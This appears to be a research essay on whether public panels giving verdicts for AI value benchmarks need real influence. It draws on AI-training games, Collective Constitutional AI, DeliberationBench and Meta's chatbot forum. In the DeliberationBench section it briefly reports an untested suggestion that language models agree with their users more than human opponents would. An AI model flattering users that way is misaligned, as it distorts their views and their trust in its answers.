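Self-interest could explain this. Each player's bonus was 5% of her winnings from one randomly drawn round, and the rate would rise to 15% in the second session. Refusing every unfair offer cost her only about 5 cents on average. If her refusals taught the AI to offer $5 instead of $2, she would gain 45 cents when such a round was drawn for her second-session bonus.

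In the second experiment, the researchers removed that motive for some participants by telling them that other people, not they, would face the AI in the follow-up session.

| Experiment | What the researchers told participants | People | Refused more unfair offers than the control group by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Your choices will train an AI that you will face later | 110 | 0.36 standard deviations |
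| First | Nothing about training | 103 | |
| Second | Your choices will train an AI that you will face later | 127 | 0.62 standard deviations |
| Second | Your choices will train an AI that only other people will face | 107 | 0.69 standard deviations |
| Second | Nothing about training | 101 | |

The last column is approximate because it was calculated from the published test statistics. A difference of 0.36 standard deviations means that the average person training the AI refused more unfair offers than roughly 64% of the control group, and a difference of 0.69 means about 75%. People who expected to face the AI themselves refused unfair offers about as often as people who didn't, and the data rule out a gap of more than about 0.3 standard deviations. Self-interest may still have contributed, but it can't account for most of the effect.

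People might also have trained the AI well for strangers in the hope that strangers would do the same for them. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes a version in which the researchers told participants that nobody in the study would meet the AI. The results were much the same, which makes this explanation unlikely.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five such experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). In one check, the researchers removed the webcam icon to test whether people were being fair because they felt watched. Participants still gave up money to make the AI fairer, according to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. This weakens the idea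 that accountability explains the result but doesn't rule it out, because participants still knew that somebody was recording their choices.

Participants came back two or three days later, and the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained the AI in the first session kept refusing unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues call this a habit, although some people may have repeated what they remembered doing. Either way, asking the same people for consequential answers and then for hypothetical answers a few days later would probably understate the difference between the two.

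### Why they refused

The experiment in which only other people would face the AI nearly isolates one kind of stake, an effect on other people. The money was real for everyone, including the control group, and the people training the AI had nothing extra to gain. Unlike the control group, they believed that strangers would have to deal with the AI they had trained.

This belief moved their choices toward a norm of fairness. But Chen and Schonger's donors gave less to an aid organisation when their decision was more likely to count. The two results are compatible because a greater chance that the decision takes effect raises both the cost and the benefit of a donor's generosity, while for someone training an AI the cost stays at a few cents and only the benefit to others grows. Treiman and colleagues point out that people accept more unfair offers when larger sums are at stake, so their participants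 might not have been willing to give up large sums.

The researchers also didn't tell participants how the AI would learn. An AI trained to increase its own earnings would stop making offers that people refuse, but one trained to keep a responder's earnings low would learn something quite different from the same refusals. Most participants seem to have assumed that refusing a bad offer would teach the AI to make better ones.

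It is less clear whether the prospect of shaping an AI made participants think harder. A session took about six minutes, which allows at most 15 seconds per round. Kool warned that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences", and that the experiment may only have brought out their natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The researchers hadn't asked participants about their motives.

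In the earlier experiments, both a fair-minded person and a calculating one who would face the AI later had reason to refuse a low offer. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tried to separate calculation from intuition by telling participants that the AI would learn to respond to offers. If a participant will later propose splits to this AI, each low offer she accepts earns her money now and teaches the AI to accept low offers, so she can keep most of the $10 in the next session. A calculating player would accept everything. Across three experiments, participants refused unfair offers, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation.

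In the study, "deliberation" means working out how to earn the most. Someone who thought for an hour and decided that an AI shouldn't put up with stingy offers would make the same choices as someone who refused them in a flash of annoyance. The study is good evidence that participants weren't maximising their earnings, but weak evidence that they hadn't thought.

### Consent without attention

In these experiments, the researchers reminded people on every round that an AI would learn from their choices. Outside the laboratory, people usually find this out from a consent notice. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, separated three possible effects of such a notice. It might select people, since those who consent may differ from those who refuse. It might change behaviour by making people aware of the training. Or it might change behaviour only if people read how their data will be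 used.

In the first of two experiments, the researchers varied whether participants could opt into AI training and whether they could read about how their choices would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, and most chose not to read. Those who read the information refused unfair offers more often, while those who opted in without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. In the second experiment, a detailed notice and a brief one produced similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour.

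The people who opted in without reading had agreed to let their choices affect an AI, and those choices had some chance of doing so. Economists' theory implies that any chance of influence above zero changes people's answers, so these participants should have behaved differently from people who knew nothing about the training. The theory could still be right if they never realized that their choices might affect an AI, but then a line in a consent form won't be enough to make most panelists believe that their answers matter.

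Participants chose whether to read the notice, so the experiment doesn't fully establish that reading it changed their behaviour. Suppose one person in five reads the notice, and these people would refuse 70% of unfair offers with or without it, while everyone else refuses 50%. A group that knew nothing about the training would contain both kinds of people and refuse 54%, only four points more than the non-readers. An experiment could easily miss a gap that small, and it would then appear that reading had changed the readers' behaviour. The 2023 experiments make a real effect more plausible because they randomly assigned who heard about the training.

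Both explanations lead to the same practical problem. Even when everyone who contributed to a dataset signed the same form, the dataset will mix answers from a minority who thought about what the AI would learn with answers from a majority who didn't, and the form can't be used to tell them apart.

### What people do and what they want an AI to do

Treiman and colleagues regard the change in behaviour as a problem for developers, because an AI that learns from it won't learn how people ordinarily behave. Treiman gives the example of drivers who know they are training a self-driving car and might drive with special care, so that the car learns to drive perfectly. But in St. Louis, where people often run short yellow lights, a car that never does so might be more dangerous.

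The same change may be an advantage for a value benchmark. Someone may accept $2 because she prefers it to nothing, without thinking the offer is fair. When she refuses it to teach an AI, she gives up money to express what she thinks the AI should do, which is the kind of judgment most value benchmarks are meant to record. The control group's choices also had real consequences, but they weren't about what an AI should do.

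People who want to influence a system may overstate their views, for example by rating something 5 instead of 4 to pull up the average. In the second experiment, people training the AI refused more $4 offers than the control group did, although Treiman and colleagues classed $4 as fair. They may sincerely have held the AI to a higher standard, or they may have exaggerated to influence what it learned. The difference may also be due to chance, since the first experiment found none at $4.

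People do not always teach an AI to be fair. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and users deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages. The company shut it down within 16 hours. Tay's users chose to talk to it, whereas Treiman and colleagues paid people to play a game with a widely shared idea of fairness. They point out that people disagree about how to allocate kidneys fairly, where waiting time, age and urgency are all relevant. On a question like that, people who believed they were training an AI might disagree more, because each would push harder for the principle they favour.

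Deciding whether to tell a user's mother that her daughter is harming herself is more like the kidney decision than the $10 one. Participants in these experiments didn't discuss anything, so the results also don't show whether the other members of a panel would restrain someone who pressed in this way or join in.

### Rules for a chatbot from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains its models with a method called Constitutional AI. Its staff write a constitution, a list of principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, a model compares two responses to a prompt and picks the one more consistent with one of the principles. The model being trained learns to produce the preferred kind of response.

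In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had members of the public supply the principles for training a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account. The project recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population in age, gender, income and region. The invitation, which appears in Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The instructions told participants that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot, and that a team of AI researchers was running it because they wanted their AI to behave in line with the public's values.

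Participants used Polis, an online platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers started with 21 example statements. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. That is about 38 votes each, although both accounts give an average of 34.

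Anthropic calls this an online deliberation process. It falls short of structured discussion, because participants read one another's claims but couldn't ask for the reasons behind them, and no expert briefed them. Huang and colleagues recommend allowing more time for deliberation and educating communities that have seen little of the technology. In this case, however, the organisers excluded people unfamiliar with it, because pilot participants had submitted confused or off-topic statements. They admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. Huang and colleagues assumed that this wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. But people who discuss generative AI with friends or family probably hold stronger views on it than people who have only heard of it.

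### How votes became principles

The Collective Intelligence Project first removed statements that were duplicate, hateful, irrelevant or impossible to carry out, which left 275. Polis then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other:

score = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B)

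Each statement's score is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other, so 90% and 80% agreement gives 0.72. The researchers took statements from the top of the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement needed the agreement of about 85% of each group, or more in one to make up for less in the other. Multiplying the shares stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also excludes almost everything that people disagree about. Statements failed whether they favoured the common good over individual rights or individual liberty over collective welfare.

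A single vote had very little influence. If participants spread their votes evenly over the 275 statements, each statement received about 139 votes. With two groups of equal size, one vote would then move a statement's score by roughly 0.01, enough to matter only if the statement was already very close to the cut-off. Writing a popular statement could affect the constitution much more. The fixed number of ideas also violates the economists' condition that an answer affects only the proposal it concerns. A participant who knew the rule would have had a reason to vote against an idea she mildly liked, to leave room for one she liked better.

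The removed statements included "The AI should report illegal activity". Huang and colleagues explain that a constitution affects only how a model responds, and a model cannot report anything unless a developer gives it a way to. The organisers would presumably also have removed a proposal that an assistant should warn the mother of a user who harms herself. They could truthfully promise to train a chatbot on the public's rules only because they left out rules that training alone couldn't implement.

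Even without that filter, the exercise would not have settled the mother's case. Most people would probably agree both that a chatbot should respect privacy and that it should protect people in danger, so both principles could reach 85%. The difficulty is deciding which comes first when they conflict, and a benchmark item tests that decision. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model, and say that in practice these trade-offs will need much more human input.

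### What the votes changed

The researchers trained two versions of a model about the size of Claude Instant, one of Anthropic's smaller products at the time. One version learned from the public's constitution and the other from Anthropic's. They used the same data, settings and number of training steps for both, so any difference in behaviour should come from the constitutions.

Pfeffer could only estimate what governments would have done without a climate assembly. Here the researchers could observe the alternative, because they also trained the model Anthropic would have produced without public input. About half of the concepts in the public's constitution were already in Anthropic's, so about half of what participants asked for could have made little difference. The new material put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

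| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language understanding | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Social bias, nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| Similarity to American political opinion | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | 2 to 3 points higher for every political group |

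Anthropic described the reduction in bias as clear but small, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. The researchers also used the same prompts for both constitutions. Anthropic later described this as probably a mistake, because the model learns a principle by comparing responses to particular prompts, and some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of them. The public can thus add a rule to the constitution without having much effect on the model trained on it.

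The last row of the table, the most awkward result for value benchmarks, comes from OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers to opinion-poll questions with the public's. The model that followed the public's rules resembled the public slightly less. Huang and colleagues think this is because participants wanted a chatbot to be impartial, so the model more often declined to give a political opinion. Participants had voted on how a chatbot should behave, whereas the poll respondents had given their own opinions. A benchmark that uses personal opinions as reference judgments would therefore give a model a lower score for behaving as people asked.

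### What the organisers promised and what they did

The experiments and the public exercise can be checked in the same way, by comparing what the organisers told people would happen with the evidence of what did happen.

| | What the organisers told participants | What the organisers report |
|---|---|---|
| Treiman and colleagues, 2023 | Your choices will train an AI that you or others will face | A follow-up session, but no results from a trained AI |
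| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | The process will result in rules to train an AI chatbot | A research model trained on those rules |

Treiman and colleagues write that the follow-up session was mainly meant to give participants a reason to care about the AI. This doesn't weaken their findings, which depend only on what participants believed.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a chatbot on the resulting rules, as their instructions had promised. But they had used the phrase "our AI Chatbot" in the invitation, and participants may well have pictured the Claude that people use. When Anthropic published the results, Claude still relied on a constitution that Anthropic employees had put together. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this exercise to the constitution for Claude 3, which it released in 2024. This documented effect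 on a product is small compared with the 95 ideas that went into the public's constitution.

Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* claims that this may be one of the first times that members of the public "intentionally directed the behavior of a large language model". Comparing the two versions supports that claim for the research model. In the announcement, the organization says only that it hopes developers will use such processes for the models they release.

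All 1,002 participants received the same instructions, so nobody can tell whether the promise affected how they voted. Treiman and colleagues' results suggest that it could have led participants who read the instructions to vote for the conduct they wanted to teach rather than the conduct they would settle for. To find out, the organisers would have needed to give some participants the same statements but tell them the rules were for a study of public opinion.

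## What this implies for deliberated value references in large benchmarks

A benchmark's makers have to decide what a panel's verdict is meant to record before they decide whether the panel needs real influence. Suppose six of the nine strangers vote against telling a relative about a user's self-harm. Researchers could report this as what the panel thinks is right, as a rule it would accept for a deployed assistant, or as a prediction of what its members would do themselves. The lack of real consequences could undermine each claim in a different way.

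### Three claims a reference judgment can make

The claim about what people think right after reflection is the least affected by hypothetical deliberation, because people can sincerely judge a case they have no power over. Their verdicts may still be distorted if they think less carefully or choose the answer that makes them look principled. There is only weak evidence that panelists think much less carefully, at least in groups with a moderator and a purpose. But Gold and colleagues found that people judged real decisions differently from invented ones.

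A claim about the rule people would accept is more vulnerable to this threat, because accepting a rule means accepting its burdens. A father who votes for strict privacy in an invented case gives up nothing, but under a real rule he might never learn that his daughter was in danger. Feddersen's voters chose the ethical option more often when their votes were less likely to affect the outcome. The threat is therefore serious when a rule could burden the panelists themselves, and smaller when it concerns only strangers, as in the Swiss votes on citizenship.

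Claims about what people would do are the most vulnerable to differences between hypothetical and real choices. In the mouse study, 66% said they would press the button and 84% pressed it, while in the study of orphans' meals, fewer people acted than had said they would. More careful discussion may not correct such predictions. A promise to adopt the panel's rule wouldn't correct them either, because voting on a rule for an assistant is a different act from telephoning a friend's mother.

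| What the reference judgment claims | How a missing consequence could make it wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| What people think right after reflection | Less careful thought, or answers meant to look principled | Better information, reasons, private votes |
| What rule they would accept for a deployed system | Panelists don't bear the rule's costs | A real chance that the rule will apply to them |
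| What they would do | People mispredict their own actions | Observing what people do |

Researchers can make the claim clear simply by wording the item carefully. "Would it be right for the assistant to tell her mother?", "Would you accept an assistant that tells parents?" and "Would you tell her mother?" are different questions, and the same person can honestly answer them differently.

### DeliberationBench and its four polls

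*DeliberationBench* uses deliberation to support a different claim, about how opinions ought to change. Hewitt and colleagues randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six language models and one of 12 topics. Three-quarters discussed the topic with the model, and the rest, a control group, talked to it about travel. The researchers measured participants' views on the topic's policy proposals before and after the conversation. They then compared the average change on each of 65 proposals with the change among people who had discussed that proposal in a deliberative poll.

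The conversations lasted about ten minutes on average, yet they tended to move opinion in the same direction as the polls did. This link was statistically significant for proposals on both American politics and chatbots, and it did not appear in the control group. But the polls also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The conversations left that gap almost unchanged and slightly increased the overall spread of opinion. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may agree with their users more than human opponents would, but they didn't test this.

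A benchmark built on changes in opinion can avoid some of the bias in hypothetical answers. If people overstate their support for a proposal by one point whenever nothing depends on the answer, they do so both before and after the discussion, so the change is unaffected. The lack of consequences would distort the comparison only if it altered how much people changed their opinions, for example because they listened less carefully.

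The participants in the four polls had different amounts of influence. America in One Room brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in 2019. They discussed five major national issues (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021). The organisers, who included a Stanford research centre, had no power over taxes or benefits, but presidential candidates from both parties took part in the sessions, so some voters may have hoped that politicians were listening. The Stanford researchers who ran two later polls in the series, with 962 participants on climate and 582 on democratic reform, couldn't enact policy on those subjects either.

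The sponsor of the remaining poll could act on the answers. In October 2023, Meta, which makes chatbots, held a forum on how chatbots should treat users. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), 1,545 people in four countries spent a weekend considering 38 proposals. *DeliberationBench* uses the answers of the 393 Americans.

Meta's commitment to use the forum's results was vague. Meta says on its website that forum results "inform" its products and policies, and gives one example, a speech-detection tool it added to its virtual worlds after an earlier forum on bullying. A Meta representative quoted by the website Democracy Technologies said that the company would "figure out how we best bring these types of democratic inputs into our system". Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, also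 presents the results as useful to other companies, researchers and governments. By the economists' definition, the forum was probably consequential for anyone who cared about chatbots, but nobody could have quantified the chance that a given answer would matter.

The models' influence resembled the results of both Meta's forum and the America in One Room polls. The polls also differed in subject, year and participants, so this resemblance doesn't show that the participants' influence made no difference. *DeliberationBench* also doesn't measure what participants believed about their influence.

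Hewitt and colleagues warn against training models to match the polls, since a model might sometimes improve people's views by moving them the other way. They also left out issues such as immigration, where the facts had changed since the last poll, and expect some of their other questions to need new polls soon. New polls would be a heavy burden for a large benchmark. At 38 proposals a weekend, 5,000 items would take 132 forums like Meta's, and organisers would have to repeat some of them every few years.

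### Simulated citizens and a panel with real power

The people Jang and colleagues tried to simulate had far more influence. President Moon said his administration would follow their verdict on the Shin-Kori reactors "no matter what" (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*). He then asked that supporters of his pledge to halt construction accept the result (World Nuclear News, *South Korean president accepts public decision*).

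Between the start and end of the deliberation, the undecided share of the panel fell from 35.8% to 3.3%. Support for resuming construction rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel, and support for halting it rose from about 28% to 39%. The split among panelists who had chosen a side changed much less. Of these, 57.0% favoured resuming at the start, 59.3% after receiving information and 59.2% after a three-day session of discussion. A reference judgment that records only this split would miss the main change, which was that a third of the panel made up their minds.

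Between 29% and 89% of the simulated citizens initially favoured resuming, depending on the model. After three rounds of discussion, all six models produced a majority for halting. Jang and colleagues also ran a version in which no agent could see what the others had written. The final shares differed from the discussion version by at most 9 points, so much of the apparent effect of discussion came from something else. The agents were also less likely to change sides when the researchers attributed an argument to a fellow participant than when they gave no source.

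The power promised to the real panel can't explain most of this failure, because five of the six models were already wrong about opinions at the start. But it does complicate the human data. The committee drew the panel from people who had answered the opening survey, when they had less reason to think their answers would decide anything than panelists did later. The rise from 57.0% to 59.3% may therefore combine the effects of information and power. Since the rise was so small, either both effects were small or they largely cancelled out.

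This is the most consequential source of human judgments in recent AI work on deliberation, and it covers only one question, about two partly built reactors. No government or company will promise to act on the result of a deliberation for every item in a large benchmark.

### Drawing fifty items out of 5,000

A developer could give every verdict in the benchmark a small chance of taking effect. Suppose it promises to draw 50 of the 5,000 items at random and adopt the panels' verdicts on them as rules for its assistant. Before the draw, each verdict has a 1% chance of being adopted, so *p* is 0.01.

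As before, a member's vote decides a nine-person panel's verdict about 27% of the time if the other eight vote at random, since 70 of the 256 possible combinations of their votes are even splits. The chance that her vote decides a rule is

0.01 × 0.27 ≈ 0.0027

or about one in 366. Suppose that thinking carefully about the item costs her time worth £2. The effort repays itself only if getting the better rule is worth more than £2 ÷ 0.0027, or about £730, to her. Even this assumes that she would certainly have voted the wrong way without thinking. If careful thought corrects her vote only one time in four, the better rule has to be worth more than £2,900.

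Few people would value one rule for a chatbot at £730 for their own sake, but they may care about others. Someone who values the better rule at a tenth of a penny for each person it affects would reach £730 if it affected 730,000 people, and a popular assistant has more users than that. However, Chen and Schonger's donors, whose choices affected strangers, didn't spend less time on a decision with a 1% chance of counting than on one that was certain to count. People may not do such sums, in which case their effort depends on motives that the draw doesn't change.

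A random draw may make answers sincere without making people put more effort into them. In a secret yes-or-no vote, even a one-in-366 chance that the result will take effect gives people a reason to answer truthfully, provided that their answer affects nothing else. But they may still vote differently than they would on a rule that was certain to take effect, because those who weigh duty against consequences may lean further towards duty when the consequences are unlikely.

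This condition is hard to meet because people build benchmarks for developers to use. If the developer or a competitor trains a model to match the other 4,950 verdicts, those verdicts also affect users, and participants who were told that only 50 would count were misinformed.

The developer could instead name the 50 items before the discussions. Each member of those panels would then know that the majority's verdict would become a rule, so £2 worth of thought would be worthwhile if the better rule were worth about £7 to her. The public would still decide 50 rules, but its influence would be concentrated on items where it could make careful thought worthwhile. The other 4,950 items would be openly hypothetical, and researchers could use the 50 to estimate how far to trust the verdicts on the rest.

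Either promise is hard to keep. The developer has to follow rules it hasn't seen, so it would want to remove items that could produce illegal or impossible ones, as the organisers of Anthropic's public constitution removed statements that training couldn't implement. If it keeps a veto, it has to say so, and participants will rightly expect less influence. Nine people are also too few to make rules for everyone. If 60% of the public favour an answer, a random panel of nine will vote against it about 27% of the time, even if members don't influence one another. Each adopted item would need a larger panel or several panels.

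### Options that need no promise

Researchers can ask participants how much influence they think they have, using Vossler and Watson's scale from 1 to 5 and a question such as "How likely is it that your group's verdict will affect how a real AI system behaves?" The question would take a few seconds, and asking it after the votes would keep it from affecting them. The answers would show whether people believed a promise of influence, and whether anyone in a supposedly hypothetical study suspected that a company would train on their verdicts. They can't show that belief changed a verdict, because people who trust AI companies may hold different values from people who don't.

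Accountability within the group doesn't depend on a real decision either. Members could write down considerations on both sides before the discussion and vote in private after it. For 5,000 half-hour discussions, two minutes of writing per person per item would add 1,500 person-hours to the existing 22,500, or about 7%. These steps should help most with claims about what people think is right, because they can encourage care but can't make anyone live with the consequences of a rule.

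| Option | What it could achieve | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the verdicts on 50 items drawn at random | Sincere votes on rules | 50 rules the developer must be ready to follow | The chance is too small to repay careful thought |
| Ask about believed influence | A check on what participants understood | One question per session | Doesn't show that belief changed the verdict |
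| Ask for reasons before a private vote | More careful judgments of what is right | About 1,500 hours for 5,000 items | Can become routine |
| Compare two arms on a subset of items | An estimate of how much consequences matter | Hundreds of groups for a single item | May not carry over to other items |

### A two-arm study on a subset of items

Only an experiment can show whether hypothetical verdicts differ enough from consequential ones to justify these costs. Researchers would recruit the panels, then randomly assign each one to a consequential or a hypothetical arm. They would tell panels in the consequential arm that the developer has committed to adopting their verdict, and panels in the hypothetical arm that nobody will act on it. The arms would otherwise be identical.

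Meta's forum used part of this design. Chang and colleagues compared participants with a control group that only answered the two surveys, which separates the effect of the event from changes in opinion over time. But everyone who deliberated did so under the same conditions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of Meta's sponsorship. Researchers should also assign people to arms only after they arrive, because a promise in the invitation can change who comes. Meta's forum invited 968 Americans, but only 393 took part and completed the final survey.

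Suppose that 50% of people would say "yes" to an item in the hypothetical arm and 60% in the consequential arm. To have an 80% chance of detecting this shift at the usual 5% level of significance, researchers need about 390 independent judgments in each arm. Judgments from the same group aren't independent, because members persuade and copy one another. Statisticians measure this with a within-group correlation, which is 0 if members' verdicts are no more alike than those of strangers and 1 if every group is unanimous. For groups of nine with a correlation of 0.3, the required number grows by a factor of

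1 + (9 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.4

This gives about 1,300 judgments, or 146 groups, in each arm. The two arms together need 2,628 people, compared with 1,545 in all of Meta's forum. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and a pilot study would have to measure it.

| Within-group correlation | Groups of nine per arm to detect a shift from 50% to 60% | Groups of nine per arm to detect a shift from 50% to 55% |
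|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 174 |
| 0.1 | 77 | 313 |
| 0.3 | 146 | 591 |
| 0.5 | 215 | 869 |

A ten-point shift is large enough to matter. If the members of a random panel of nine voted independently, an increase in support for "yes" from 50% to 60% would raise the chance of a "yes" majority from 50% to 73%. Smaller shifts are much harder to detect. Even if a study with 146 groups per arm found no difference, its margin of error would allow for a shift of about 7 points in either direction.

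For a single item, the two arms need about 1,300 hours of participants' time. Testing 50 items separately would take nearly 66,000 hours, almost three times as long as creating the entire benchmark. Researchers could instead assign one group from each arm to each of many items and estimate the average shift. But consequences may shift answers towards "yes" on some items and towards "no" on others, as they did with the mice and the meals, and these shifts would cancel out in the average. The researchers would have to predict the direction of the shift for each item beforehand, for example towards whichever answer requires less sacrifice from panelists.

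They could also save money by recording a private vote before the discussion. Because these votes are independent, about 44 groups per arm would be enough to detect a ten-point shift. If consequences already change people's first votes, the effect doesn't depend on discussion, but if they change only the final votes, detecting the effect would take the full 146 groups.

The best items for this study are those on which opinion is divided and a real rule could leave panelists worse off, because consequences are most likely to matter there. If consequences made no difference to judgments on these items, researchers would have good reason to use hypothetical panels for easier ones. The same result on easy items alone would be weak evidence about the hard ones.

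### How often people change their answers anyway

People sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants up to ten times over two weeks which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. The researchers changed the order of the patients and their characteristics between sessions so that participants would be less likely to recognise repeated questions.

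In the larger of the two studies, the 52 participants almost always gave the same answer each time they saw one of three easy comparisons. On three controversial ones, they departed from their own usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. The published averages and standard deviations imply that two answers from the same person to the same controversial comparison would differ more often, about 17% to 20% of the time, because either answer can be the unusual one.

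*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found similar rates. The 404 people it analysed, who had all completed at least three sessions, changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when each patient had advantages that the other lacked.

These figures describe individuals, whereas a benchmark usually records the share of people who give each answer. Suppose 100 people are evenly divided on an item and answer it twice. If ten switch from "yes" to "no" and ten from "no" to "yes", 20 people have changed their answers but the split is still 50 to 50. Now suppose the second answers will have real consequences, and 15 people switch to "yes" and five to "no". Again 20 people have changed their answers, but 60% now say "yes". Since the number of people who switched is the same in both cases, researchers have to measure the net shift.

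Researchers who ask the same people a hypothetical and then a consequential version of an item need a second group that answers the hypothetical version twice. A study that gives the two versions to separate groups doesn't need this check, because its sample-size calculation already allows for random variation in individual answers.

Changing an answer is also a poor sign of carelessness. Boerstler and colleagues found no evidence that people changed their answers because they had rushed. On the controversial comparisons, participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case. A window asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so misclicks don't explain the result. People changed their answers most when the two patients seemed about equally deserving.

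Researchers who re-ask panelists after two weeks could mistake a careful person who is torn for a careless one. Someone who always favours the patient with more children will look consistent even after hardly any thought. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants' answers changed because they came to consider fewer characteristics, while others' seemed to vary at random. They argue that AI systems should follow genuine changes of view and ignore changes caused by tiredness or inattention, but choices alone don't show why an answer changed.

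Interviews can help tell them apart. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes a participant who had said a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, but then found them relevant while reasoning through a comparison, as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. Other participants wanted more information and said it could change their judgment. A panel ought to produce changes like these, and its written reasons would let researchers see why someone had changed their mind.

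All three kidney studies had participants judge invented patients alone, so they don't show whether real influence or discussion would make people's answers steadier. The two-arm study could test this by asking panelists the same item again two weeks later. Detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share who change their answer would take about 290 people per arm, or roughly 1,000 assuming the same within-group correlation of 0.3.

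### False promises and strategic answers

Lying would be an easy way to try to convince panelists that their verdicts have consequences. Most experiments on mock juries did this, but those researchers needed the belief to last only an hour and could explain the deception afterwards. A benchmark's makers would have to deceive thousands of people, and once they published the results, anyone could check whether a developer had adopted any of the verdicts. Later panels would then have good reason to doubt even a truthful promise. Lying may also fail to convince people, since 64% of the students who were told they were advising a department chair doubted that their opinions would have any impact.

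A truthful promise has to be specific enough to check. The developer could state how many verdicts it will adopt, how it will choose them, how long the rules will apply and when it may refuse. It could then publish the items drawn and what it did with each. A vaguer statement, such as "your answers may help to shape AI", can be true, but each participant will form a different idea of how likely their verdict is to be adopted. Researchers also shouldn't tell a hypothetical panel that nothing will follow from a verdict if they expect developers to train models on it.

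Another objection is that real influence gives people a reason to answer strategically. On a rating scale, someone whose honest answer is 4 may say 5 to pull up the average. Researchers can remove this particular incentive by using the median, the middle answer when all nine are put in order. If the others answer 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, the median is 2 whether she answers 4 or 5. She has no reason to exaggerate because it can't pull the median towards her view. A yes-or-no vote by secret ballot is a simpler way to remove the incentive.

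Neither method deals with panelists who vote based on concerns beyond the item, such as one who favours telling the mother in this case but votes "no" to protect users' privacy in general. Organised groups may also try to get their members onto panels that make rules for a popular product. This is harder when panelists are selected by lot than when they are recruited from whoever signs up online.

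How much strategic voting matters depends on what the reference judgment is supposed to record. If it should record which rules people would accept, the panelist's worry about privacy in general belongs in the answer, because a deployed rule would have wider effects. If it should record what she thinks is right in this case, her "no" is wrong, and the panel would have given a better answer if its decision had carried no consequences.
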